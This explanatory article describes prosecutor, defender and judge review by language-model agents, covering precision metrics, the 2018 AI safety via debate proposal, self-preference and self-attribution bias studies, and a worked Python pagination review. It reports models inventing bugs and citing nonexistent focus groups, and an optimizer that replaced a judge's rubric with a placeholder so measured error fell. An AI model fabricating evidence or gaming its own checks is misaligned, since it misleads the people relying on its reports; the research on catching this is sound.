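# Prosecutor, defender and judge roles in adversarial review by language-model agents

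## What is prosecutor, defender and judge review?

Prosecutor, defender and judge review is a method for checking work, most often computer code, by having AI agents argue over its flaws. The prosecutor only looks for flaws. The defender answers each alleged flaw, either refuting it with evidence or conceding it. The judge reads both sides and the work itself, then decides which flaws are real. Researchers had already tried most parts of the method in studies of debate between AI systems, software security and simulated court hearings. In 2026 it became available to working programmers as ready-made instructions for coding agents.

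### Agents and roles

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent built on such a model is commonly defined as an autonomous system that uses reasoning, planning, memory and tools to take in information and act towards a goal (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*). The agent works in a loop. It reads a file or runs a command, takes in the result and chooses the next step. Its context is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer, including instructions, file contents and its own earlier output.

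A subagent is an agent that another agent or program starts for one limited task, usually with its own context. The orchestrator is the agent or program that starts the subagents, passes them material and enforces the order of steps. *Find Bugs*, an instruction file for coding agents from skills.sh, sets up a review by three isolated subagents that communicate only through files in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

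The prosecutor produces a list of findings. Each finding describes one alleged flaw, its location, the reason for thinking it is a flaw and its claimed consequence. The defender responds to every finding, and the judge then rules each one upheld, dismissed or unresolved. A false alarm is a finding that turns out not to be a real flaw.

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. GPT-4 flagged a function in one contract for re-entrancy, a weakness that lets an outside program call back into a contract before the contract has updated its records. A second GPT-4 agent replied that the suspicious line, `Transfer`, only writes an entry to a log and calls no outside program. This reply refutes the finding, and anyone who can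 read the code can check it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports. Write TP for the real flaws in the report (true positives), FP for the false alarms (false positives) and FN for the real flaws that the report misses (false negatives). Then:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
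- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A reviewer therefore gains little by flagging every line or by reporting only one flaw it is sure of.

Suppose a program contains 10 real flaws. The prosecutor reports 20 findings, of which 8 are real. After the defender replies, the judge dismisses 10 of the 12 false alarms, but also one of the 8 real flaws.

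| | Findings | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's list | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Upheld by the judge | 9 | 7 | 2 | 78% | 70% | 0.74 |

In this case, the defender and the judge improve only precision. They work from the prosecutor's list, so they cannot recover the two flaws missing from it, and they also lose a third flaw that the prosecutor had found. Unless the judge is allowed to add findings, recall cannot rise after the prosecutor's step.

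Real figures can be much worse than these. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement by David, Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-4 examined code involved in 52 attacks on financial smart contracts. The model found 32 of 73 vulnerabilities, a recall of 43.8%, and raised 740 false alarms. These counts give a precision of about 4% and an F1 of roughly 0.08.

### The problem of false alarms

The wording of the request may be part of the reason agents report bugs that don't exist. According to skills.sh's *Adversarial Review*, another instruction file, an agent told to find bugs will find them "even if it has to invent them". *How To Be A World-Class Agentic Engineer* (systematicls, 2026) attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users and give them what they ask for. One remedy it suggests is a neutral request to follow the logic of each component and report all findings.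 These are programmers' observations, and neither text quantifies the effect.

Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one vulnerability per contract, and the result was correct in 33.3% of trials. When they asked for up to three and drew one at random, the share fell to 18.0%. But the longer lists contained the right answer more often, and a selector that already knew the answer would have succeeded in 64.1% of trials. Asking for more vulnerabilities produces more correct findings and more false ones, so the benefit depends on how well the reviewer separates them.

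The problem also arises outside code. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the use of AI for red teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses in one's own work. Between May and September 2025, GiveWell, which researches charitable programmes and directs donations to them, tested several models on its research in six areas, including malaria vaccines, bed nets and water chlorination. Staff prompted the model to produce 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering, check each for novelty and likely impact, and select the top 15.

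About 85% of the critiques seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on misunderstandings, and about 15% were useful. By December 2025, staff had the impression that the useful share had risen to around 30%, but they had not systematically retested it. GiveWell's team thought four of about 15 critiques of the water chlorination research were worth considering further, compared with two of about 25 on the treatment of acute malnutrition. The prompt may have contributed to the low share of useful critiques, because it told the model to deliver 15 even if it could identify only three serious weaknesses.

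Some critiques cited invented evidence. One suggested that free chlorine dispensers might weaken officials' incentive to invest in piped water, and cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell's researchers thought the concern was plausible but found that the focus groups did not exist. When they asked a follow-up question, the model could not substantiate the claim. Cases like this are difficult for any judge, who should dismiss the evidence but may still need to consider the concern.

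GiveWell's percentages also don't strictly measure precision. A critique could be correct and still fall among the 85% if it made no difference to the conclusions or if GiveWell's models already covered it. Hu and colleagues similarly divide their false positives into factual errors, such as the misread `Transfer` line, and real weaknesses that no attacker had exploited, perhaps because they were too minor or unprofitable. A defender can refute a factual error by pointing to the code, but has to argue about the consequences of a real weakness.

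Each GiveWell report took about 75 minutes of staff time, including about an hour to review the output. A defender and a judge would take over that review. GiveWell had considered using several agents in sequence, but thought its existing approach was sufficient. A commenter who appears to be on its staff later replied to the forum post *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*. The commenter said GiveWell had a new multi-agent system that performs better than the published one, but gave no figures. In notes to a podcast episode recorded in August 2026, GiveWell still described "more limited success" with AI critique than with AI that checks its cost-effectiveness models for errors.

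### Where the design comes from

The idea of having AI systems argue before a judge dates from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

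"AI safety via debate" draws an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Let H be a judge that can check a statement quickly, in polynomial time. If an agent supplies an answer x to a question q and H only has to check it, the system can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers a wider class. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A review with a single rebuttal has the form with one reply, so a finding x stands if H still accepts it after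 every possible rebuttal y. Real agents do not play perfectly, and a defender may miss a rebuttal that would have defeated the finding.

In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. One of the paper's thought experiments is closer to the later review roles. Alice claims that a proof of several thousand pages is wrong and names the lemma with the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that the human can check. Alice cannot switch to another lemma when she is losing, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

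Later work on debate gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020, in which the dishonest side can build an argument too long and tangled for the honest side to answer briefly. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which debate did not make judges more accurate. The paper itself reports that judges became more accurate after the debaters trained against each other.

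GPTLens, built by Hu and colleagues in 2023, uses opposed roles to find flaws in smart contracts. An auditor, equivalent to the prosecutor, generates many possible vulnerabilities. A critic scores each one for correctness, severity and profitability to an attacker, and the system keeps the highest scorers. Both roles run on GPT-4. Hu and colleagues argue that this can work because assessing a stated vulnerability is easier than finding one in a whole contract. They tested 13 contracts, three times each. An auditor limited to one answer, with no critic, found the known vulnerability at least once in 5 contracts (38.5%), while an auditor with three answers and a critic found it in 10 (76.9%). The share of trials in which the vulnerability was found rose less, from 33.3% to 46.2%, and reached 59.0% with a second auditor. All 13 contracts had a reported vulnerability, so the test could not show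 how the critic would treat sound code.

GPTLens has no defender. Its critic, which is instructed to be "meticulous and harsh", both attacks the findings and judges them. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) assigns the judging to a separate agent and adds another agent to defend the code.

Courtroom terms were already in use by then, mostly in work about law. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) sketched a simulated trial with judge, jury, attorney, witness and clerk agents. In *AgentCourt*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) simulated trials of 1,000 real civil cases from Chinese courts, using two lawyer agents and a judge. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) counts AgentCourt among the early systems of its kind. Its purpose was to improve the lawyers, and whether the judge ruled correctly was secondary. After the 1,000 cases, the lawyers scored 12.1% better than the original agents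 on a test of courtroom reasoning. In *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) describes CourtEval, a 2025 system that applied courtroom roles to evaluating text instead of legal cases. A grader scores a piece of writing, a critic challenges the score, a defender argues for the writing, and the grader revises the score after considering both.

The version for coding agents followed in March 2026, when systematicls proposed a bug finder, an adversary and a referee, each with a points system that pulls it in a different direction. danpeg, in *bug-hunt*, turned the proposal into an instruction file and credits the article. The names vary from one design to the next:

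| Design | Prosecutor | Defender | Judge | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTLens | Auditor | None | Critic, who also attacks the findings | A list of vulnerabilities |
| CourtEval | Critic | Defender | Grader | One quality score |
| systematicls | Bug finder | Adversary | Referee | A list of bugs |
| danpeg | Hunter | Skeptic | Referee | A list of bugs |
| skills.sh, *Find Bugs* | Search | Adversary | Judge | A list of bugs |

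The word "adversary" can mislead, because in these files the adversary opposes the bug finder and so defends the code. *Adversarial Review* says this arrangement will produce far fewer false alarms, but it gives no measurements. It advises against the full procedure for simple reviews, where a single neutral prompt is usually enough.

### How it differs from the 2018 debate

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters have the same role, which is to state an answer, defend it and attack the other's. The two must be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute, and Irving and colleagues suggest running both on the same model. They would also correct any advantage of speaking first, for instance by having both sides speak at once.

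The review roles are deliberately unequal. Only the prosecutor can open an issue, and it has no rival version of the work to defend. The defender responds, and may concede one point without losing the others. Because of this inequality, a prosecutor reviewing flawless work has no real issues to report, and under a points system it earns nothing for an empty list. The original debate game does not have this problem, because two debaters who both know the right answer can give the same one.

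A review also differs from a debate in structure. When both sides play optimally, a debate follows one line of argument to its end, and a debater who switches to another line concedes. A review of 20 findings consists of 20 small disputes, each with its own verdict, and a mistake on one need not make the others wrong.

Debate is also a training method. Irving and colleagues hope that agents will become honest over many games because honesty wins. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Prosecutor, defender and judge review is instead applied to finished work, usually with models not trained for these roles. Promising a model points in a prompt changes its instructions but does not train it, so Irving and colleagues' 2018 argument for honesty does not apply.

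### How common the roles are

Many multi-agent debate designs include a judge, but few have a fixed prosecutor and defender. Motger and colleagues surveyed 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. Apart from debaters, the most common role was the judge, which appeared in 38.4% of designs. Summarizers appeared in 21.9%, leaders who manage the discussion in 17.2%, verifiers who check facts or test outputs in 6.0%, and editors who write up the result in 3.3%. The agents decided the outcome collectively in 52.3% of designs, frequently by majority vote, while a judge decided it in 39.1%.

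The survey gives prosecution and defence as one example of an assigned stance, a position that an agent must argue regardless of the evidence. In Courtroom-FND, for example, two agents argue over whether a news item is fake and swap sides between rounds. The survey's definition of debate requires an actual discussion, which excludes GPTLens because its feedback goes only one way. The last search for papers was in July 2025, eight months before the bug finder, adversary and referee pattern appeared.

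## Why should an agent not judge its own work or its own findings?

The usual argument for separate roles comes from conflict-of-interest rules, under which whoever produces something, or argues for it, should not also decide whether it is sound. Banks follow a version called maker-checker control, which requires at least two people to complete a transaction. In *Adversarial Code Review*, a guide from the software company Augment Code, Galstian (2026) applies the same rule to coding agents, so the agent that writes a change never certifies it. The argument covers four arrangements, and the expected error differs in each.

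### Four conflicts and the errors they predict

An agent that reviews its own work is likely to be lenient. If it reviews code in the same conversation in which it wrote it, the assumptions behind the code are still in its context. For example, an agent that assumed a list can never be empty has little reason to look for the crash an empty list would cause.

A prosecutor that rules on its own findings is likely to uphold false alarms, because it is instructed to find flaws and each dismissal works against that goal. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), some agents search software for defects and others try to disprove what they report. The final protocol requires the searching agents to explain why each finding might be wrong before they submit it. In two campaigns that followed this protocol, the later stages still rejected 25 of 30 findings. Across all seven targets they rejected about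 135 of 171, or 79%, although Agarwal compiled that figure afterwards from campaigns with differing procedures. A prosecutor judging its own findings would presumably have upheld many of the rejected ones.

A defender with the power to acquit is likely to dismiss real flaws, since it needs only a plausible refutation. In Agarwal's method, the agents that try to disprove findings come close to having this power, because a finding passes the first stage only if none of them refutes it from the code. They unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. The finding was later revived, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

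A judge that can also change the work can act unchecked. If it upholds a finding and writes the repair itself, no prosecutor has examined the new code, and the judge is now an author reviewing its own work. Galstian recommends giving the reviewer read-only tools and leaving repairs to a separate agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system in which no component both proposes and applies a change. In an early prototype, an optimizer had replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the system adopted the change because the measured error fell.

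### What "interest" means for a model

Three influences can bias a language model's verdict, even though the model gains nothing when its code passes review. Separating the roles affects each influence differently. The table assumes that all the roles run on one model and that each starts in a fresh context, a new session with no earlier conversation.

| Influence | How it arises | Effect of separating the roles |
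|---|---|---|
| One-sided instruction | The prompt tells the agent to attack or to defend | The prosecutor and defender keep it, but the judge does not have it |
| Commitment to earlier text | The agent's own words are already in its context | A fresh context largely removes it |
| Preference for its own output | The model rates text it produced more highly than equally good text from elsewhere | It remains wherever the model has it |

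Giving an agent a new role name is not enough to separate the judge from the prosecutor and defender. If one agent plays all three roles in turn in the same conversation, it still has the instructions and arguments from the first two roles in its context when it judges.

### Commitment to earlier text

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied only where an action appeared in a conversation. Ten models rated code patches and other actions, such as forwarding a confidential email. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new context. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single answer. All the models showed some tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn, though not in every setting.

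The researchers checked the model's ratings of patches to real software projects against test results. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one answer. Ratings rose more for broken patches, which a reviewer should reject, than for working ones.

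Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, but moving the material to a new context largely avoided it. The bias was also weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's patch in the rating model's turn. A developer who tests self-review on prepared examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work on the agent's own code. Khullar and colleagues tested short tasks, not long sessions with many turns.

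Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The difference is the "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own turn.

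The benefit was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as the user's text, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, and a fresh context cannot supply it.

### Preference for a model's own output

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported early evidence of self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. These figures are hard to interpret, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

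Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate preference from quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. It made the choice twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers counted a preference only if it chose its own answer both times. They defined self-preference as:

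β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ is the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models. Subtracting the baseline helps remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, with ρ = 0.741, ρ₀ = 0.434 and β = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers over its own, with β = −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had β close to zero. The results do not support a general rule that models favour their own work, but they are a good reason to measure self-preference in the particular model that will act as judge.

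The method assumes that the paired answers are equal in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, in a sample chosen to be difficult, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Only about 3% of the questions involved writing code, so the figures may not apply to code review.

A second study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found no self-preference when the judge did not know who had produced the work. To remove writing style from the comparison, the researchers had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score, but the difference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the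 strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

A bias appeared again when the prompt labelled who had made a selection. The average score was about 4.9 out of seven when the prompt described the selection as the judge's own, compared with 4.5 when it attributed the selection to another language model. The gap was almost the same whether the label was true or false. Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating authorship has little effect, since it typically moved ratings of code patches by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The two results are fairly close, because a 0.4-point shift out of seven is also modest. An orchestrator can avoid any effect of these labels by leaving authorship out of the material it gives the judge.

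When one model plays every role, any preference for its own output should apply equally to the prosecutor's findings and the defender's replies. But if that model also wrote the code under review, the preference could bias the judge toward the defence.

### Self-verification and outside verification

Models may also fail to correct their own mistakes, which makes biased ratings a bigger problem. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had five models answer 3,000 questions step by step. Each question required combining facts from several passages. Average accuracy was 76.7% without checking, 75.2% when the model checked each of its own steps, and 85.6% when a separate verifier checked them.

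Self-verification sometimes helped. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.6% to 74.3%, and it raised the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 48.9% to 52.4%. The separate verifier also had the advantage of special training, because Kwon and colleagues had trained it on about 11,500 examples of valid and invalid reasoning. They built it from Qwen3-8B, one of the five models tested, whose own accuracy rose from 80.6% without checking to 86.3% with the verifier. A useful checker can therefore come from the same base model as the model it checks, but this one had training that the ordinary judge in a review lacks.

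In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models without such training on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

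The verifier received the problem and the answer as a separate task, so commitment to an earlier turn probably doesn't explain the result. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models have already checked their work before answering. Qwen3 models did so without being asked in 96% of outputs, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. The second check would also find little if it shared the weaknesses of the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries of copies of one Qwen3 model.

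The wider literature also favours outside checks. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists mixed and often negative results for self-correction without outside feedback, and improvements in every listed case with external or stronger feedback. But that feedback can include a sound verifier or a signal showing when the model's answer is right, both of which are much stronger evidence than another agent's opinion.

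### The bias toward acceptance

A judge with no connection to the work can still be too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each piece of feedback pointed out a problem or suggested a fix, much like a prosecutor's finding. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

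Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid items. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model. The judges were mostly assessing another model's output, so favouritism cannot be the main explanation.

Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time. A prosecutor's list may contain a far larger share of errors. In the earlier example, only 8 of the 20 findings are real. The same judge would uphold almost all of the real flaws and 9 of the 12 false alarms, raising precision only from 40% to about 46%.

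Adding more judges helped little. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the models caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues did not give the judges a rebuttal. A defender's reply would at least present a claim that conflicts with the finding, and the judge could not accept both.

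### How far the legal analogy goes

The legal principle that no one may judge their own case applies most directly to a prosecutor that rules on its own findings. In the 1955 case In re Murchison, a Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret as a "one-man grand jury", accused two of them of contempt and then convicted them himself. The US Supreme Court overturned the convictions, reasoning that someone who took part in the accusation cannot be wholly disinterested in the outcome.

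Research on wrongful convictions suggests that the problem does not require bad faith. In 2006, the legal scholars Keith Findley and Michael Scott described "tunnel vision", in which investigators and prosecutors settle on a suspect, look for evidence of guilt and discount evidence that points elsewhere. They attributed it partly to institutional pressure and partly to ordinary habits of thought, such as seeking confirmation of what one already believes. Institutional pressure has no clear equivalent in a model, but these habits have a rough parallel, since Khullar and colleagues found that models answering multiple-choice questions rated an option more highly after choosing it.

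The courtroom analogy is weaker as a guide to remedies. Courts protect a judge's independence partly through secure tenure and pay, but a model has no career to protect. A human judge takes an oath and can face consequences for breaking it, whereas a judge agent's neutrality depends on its training and prompt. Parties to a trial can usually appeal to different judges, but an agent review has no appeal unless its designer adds one, and a second agent running on the same model may repeat the first one's mistake.

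Courts and code reviews may also weigh errors differently. Criminal law is designed to protect the innocent, even though some guilty people will go free as a result. A team reviewing software that handles payments may prefer investigating several false alarms to missing one real flaw.

### Could one reviewer weigh both sides?

A single reviewer with balanced instructions could list the possible flaws, consider the best answer to each and then decide. This would cost less than running three agents, and no information would be lost in passing material between them. A reviewer that starts in a fresh context also has no commitment to the author's earlier text. Galstian cites SWR-Bench, an evaluation of code review in which multi-agent approaches did worse than a simple single-reviewer baseline.

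Better instructions can also reduce some of the biases. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers one criterion at a time, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in the models with a marked bias. In Tsui's tests, adding the single word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

But the results vary with the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that a second check by the same model gave useful information on one set of reasoning questions, especially for some models. On questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, the check's value varied by model and sometimes by prompt wording. The paper suggests this may be because a model can notice shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent but false answer.

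A single reviewer also has to judge findings it has just written. This is similar to the condition where Khullar and colleagues measured the largest loss of accuracy, although their models were rating patches rather than accusations. Telling the reviewer to be balanced does not remove its findings from the context. A practical compromise is to have one agent write the findings and a second, in a fresh context, check them against the code. This separates accusation from judgment without a dedicated defender, which is then worth adding only if it finds rebuttals the judge would have missed.

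The case for keeping the author out of the review is stronger than the case for dividing the review among a prosecutor, a defender and a judge. The self-review experiments mostly compare a model checking its own work with an outside check, and they do not show that the outside check must be split into these roles.

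## What happens, step by step, in one review?

This section follows the review of a single line of Python from start to finish. The function below should return page `n` of a list, counting from page 0, with `size` items per page.

```python
def get_page(items, n, size):
    return items[n*size:(n+1)*size+1]
```

The part in square brackets is a slice, which takes the items from the first position up to, but not including, the second. A review of this function has five steps:

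1. Freeze the work. The orchestrator records the exact version under review and writes down what the code should do.
2. Prosecute. The prosecutor reads the work in a fresh context and returns a list of findings. If the list is empty, the orchestrator goes straight to the report.
3. Rebut. The defender reads the work and the findings, then refutes or concedes each one, or states what it could not establish.
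4. Judge. The judge reads the work, the findings and the replies, and rules each finding upheld, dismissed or unresolved.
5. Report. The orchestrator lists the upheld findings by severity, followed by the unresolved ones. It keeps the dismissed findings so that a person can check them.

Without the first step, which freezes the code, the agents may argue about different versions of it. Suppose a programmer deletes the `+1` after the prosecutor has reported it. The defender then counts the items on a page, gets the right number and refutes a finding that was true. skills.sh's *Find Bugs* begins by deleting the files from the previous run, but has no step that freezes the code. A pipeline listed on SkillsMP repairs bugs unless the user chooses a scan-only option, so the code needs to stay frozen until the judge has ruled.

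### What each role receives and must prove

| Role | Receives | Must return | May not | Must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | The frozen work and its intended behaviour | Findings with a location, reason and consequence, or an empty list | Change the work or rule on its own findings | That a specific input or sequence of events causes the claimed consequence |
| Defender | The frozen work and the findings | A refutation, a concession or an open question for every finding | Change the work, add findings or skip any | Every fact it relies on, such as a check elsewhere in the program |
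| Judge | The frozen work, the findings and the replies | One verdict per finding, with a reason | Change the work or rule on a flaw that nobody alleged | That its reason rests on the code or on an executed check |

An executed check is a test or program run whose result the agents cannot change by arguing. Published instructions differ from this table in places. For instance, skills.sh's *Adversarial Review* lets the judge note new issues that the other agents missed. No defender has responded to such an issue, so it should go into a new review rather than straight into the list of upheld findings.

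Tool permissions enforce these limits more reliably than instructions do. Wahi runs PROCTOR's subagents without write tools and in isolated workspaces, so they cannot apply a change. In *Find Bugs*, the prosecutor can run commands, while the defender and judge can only search, read and write files. All three can therefore overwrite the code, but the defender and judge cannot run the function to test the findings they check.

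### The prosecutor's findings

The prosecutor returns three findings about the pagination function:

- It returns one item too many. With a page size of 3, page 0 contains four items, and the last of them appears again on page 1.
- It crashes when the list is empty.
- It mishandles negative page numbers. With ten items and a page size of 3, page −2 returns the fifth to eighth items instead of an error.

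Each finding includes an input that another agent can try. This is more useful than a remark that the function "lacks input validation", which the defender could not refute and the judge could not test. *Find Bugs* also requires a severity, a file and line range, an explanation of how someone could trigger the bug, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The orchestrator removes the confidence and the score before the defender reads the findings, to discourage it from picking the findings that are easiest to refute. But it leaves the severity, which determines the score, so the defender can still work out how many points each finding is worth.

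*Adversarial Review* asks the prosecutor to suggest a fix as well. In PROCTOR, Wahi forbids the agent that diagnoses a failure from drafting the fix, because a model may invent an explanation to justify an edit it was already inclined to make. A review can avoid this problem by leaving fixes until after the verdicts.

The prosecutor must be free to report that it found nothing wrong. In *Tribunal*, a set of review instructions described in hekman316's *I stopped trusting Claude's code reviews*, the prosecutor may return an empty list, so it has no reason to invent problems when a change is clean. The orchestrator's instructions in the skills.sh listing for danpeg's bug-hunt (2026) include the statement that "a clean report is a good result". *Find Bugs* instead encourages the prosecutor to report more problems by giving it a high score of 85 to beat. Even matching that score would take eight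 critical findings and one moderate one, which is absurd for a one-line function.

### The defender's replies

The defender concedes the extra item, because the slice runs from position 0 to position 3 inclusive. It refutes the claim about the empty list. In Python, a slice that extends past the end of a list returns whatever items exist, so slicing an empty list returns an empty list.

The negative page number is harder. The defender finds that the website's request handler rejects negative numbers before calling the function. But the function is also part of a library that other programs import, and the defender cannot see their code. It reports the check it found and says it cannot tell whether every caller has one.

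SkillsMP's *Skeptic*, a set of instructions for the defender, allows all three replies, labelled "DISPROVE", "ACCEPT" and "MANUAL_REVIEW". For most findings, the defender must read the cited code, the code around it and any other file the finding mentions, then cite the lines that refute the claim. If a refutation depends on a software framework handling the problem automatically, the defender must check this in the framework's documentation. The defender may not add its own findings.

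The same file lists 15 classes of finding that the defender must dismiss without reading the code, including missing rate limits, log injection and any bug that appears only in test files. The list saves time and makes decisions consistent, but some entries assume a disputed fact that the defender should check. For example, the defender must dismiss complaints that only the user's browser checks permissions, on the ground that the server enforces them, without confirming that it does.

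A defender must also be allowed to concede every finding. Implexa's *adversarial review* calls for at least one disagreement per review and warns that an agent with none may be "rubber-stamping". If the prosecutor had reported only the extra item, this quota would push the defender to dispute a true finding. The same instructions have a useful third label, "MODIFY", for when the issue is real but the suggested fix is wrong.

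### The judge's verdicts

| Finding | Defender's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One item too many | Concedes | Upheld. A run with ten items and a page size of 3 returns four items. |
| Crash on an empty list | Refutes: slicing an empty list returns an empty list | Dismissed. A run returns an empty list without an error. |
| Negative page numbers | Shows one caller that checks, but cannot see the others | Unresolved. The answer depends on callers outside the frozen work. |

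The judge needs to choose tests that would fail if the alleged flaw were real, because only then does a passing test refute the finding. For example, if it tested the first page of a list with only three items, the function would return three items and appear correct even with the flaw.

The judge must also rule only on what the prosecutor alleged, which was a crash on an empty list. The function does crash if a caller passes Python's `None` value instead of a list, but upholding the finding for that reason would credit the prosecutor with a problem it never reported and the defender had no chance to answer.

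Instructions differ on how much of the work the judge should examine. danpeg's bug-hunt, as listed on skills.sh, requires both the defender and the judge to read the code independently. *Find Bugs* tells the judge to rely mainly on the arguments but permits spot checks. In the empty-list case, a judge relying mainly on the arguments could accept a confident but mistaken statement about how slices work.

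When the judge returns the third verdict, "unresolved", it should also name the evidence that would settle the question, so that the person who receives the verdict doesn't have to repeat the whole investigation. Here, that evidence could be a list of all the callers, or a statement in the library's documentation that page numbers must not be negative.

### The burden of proof

In the finding about negative pages, the prosecutor has shown that the function returns the wrong items, and the defender has shown that one caller prevents this. Neither has shown what the remaining callers do, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

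*Find Bugs* requires its judge to "PICK A WINNER", so the judge cannot leave a verdict unresolved and would have to guess about code it cannot see. SkillsMP's *Skeptic* advises the defender to accept a finding when in doubt, which puts the burden of proof on the defence. hekman316's *Tribunal* does much the same by keeping every accusation unless the judge can defend the code against it. Agents Playbook's *Adversarial Bug-Hunt Pattern* puts the burden on the prosecution, which must produce a failing reproduction before anything counts as a bug. A call to the function with page −2 would meet that requirement only if the function is supposed to handle negative numbers.

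A sensible rule is that each side proves the facts it introduces. The prosecutor must show how the failure happens. If the defender replies that a safeguard elsewhere prevents the failure, the defender must show where the safeguard is and that it covers every route to the code.

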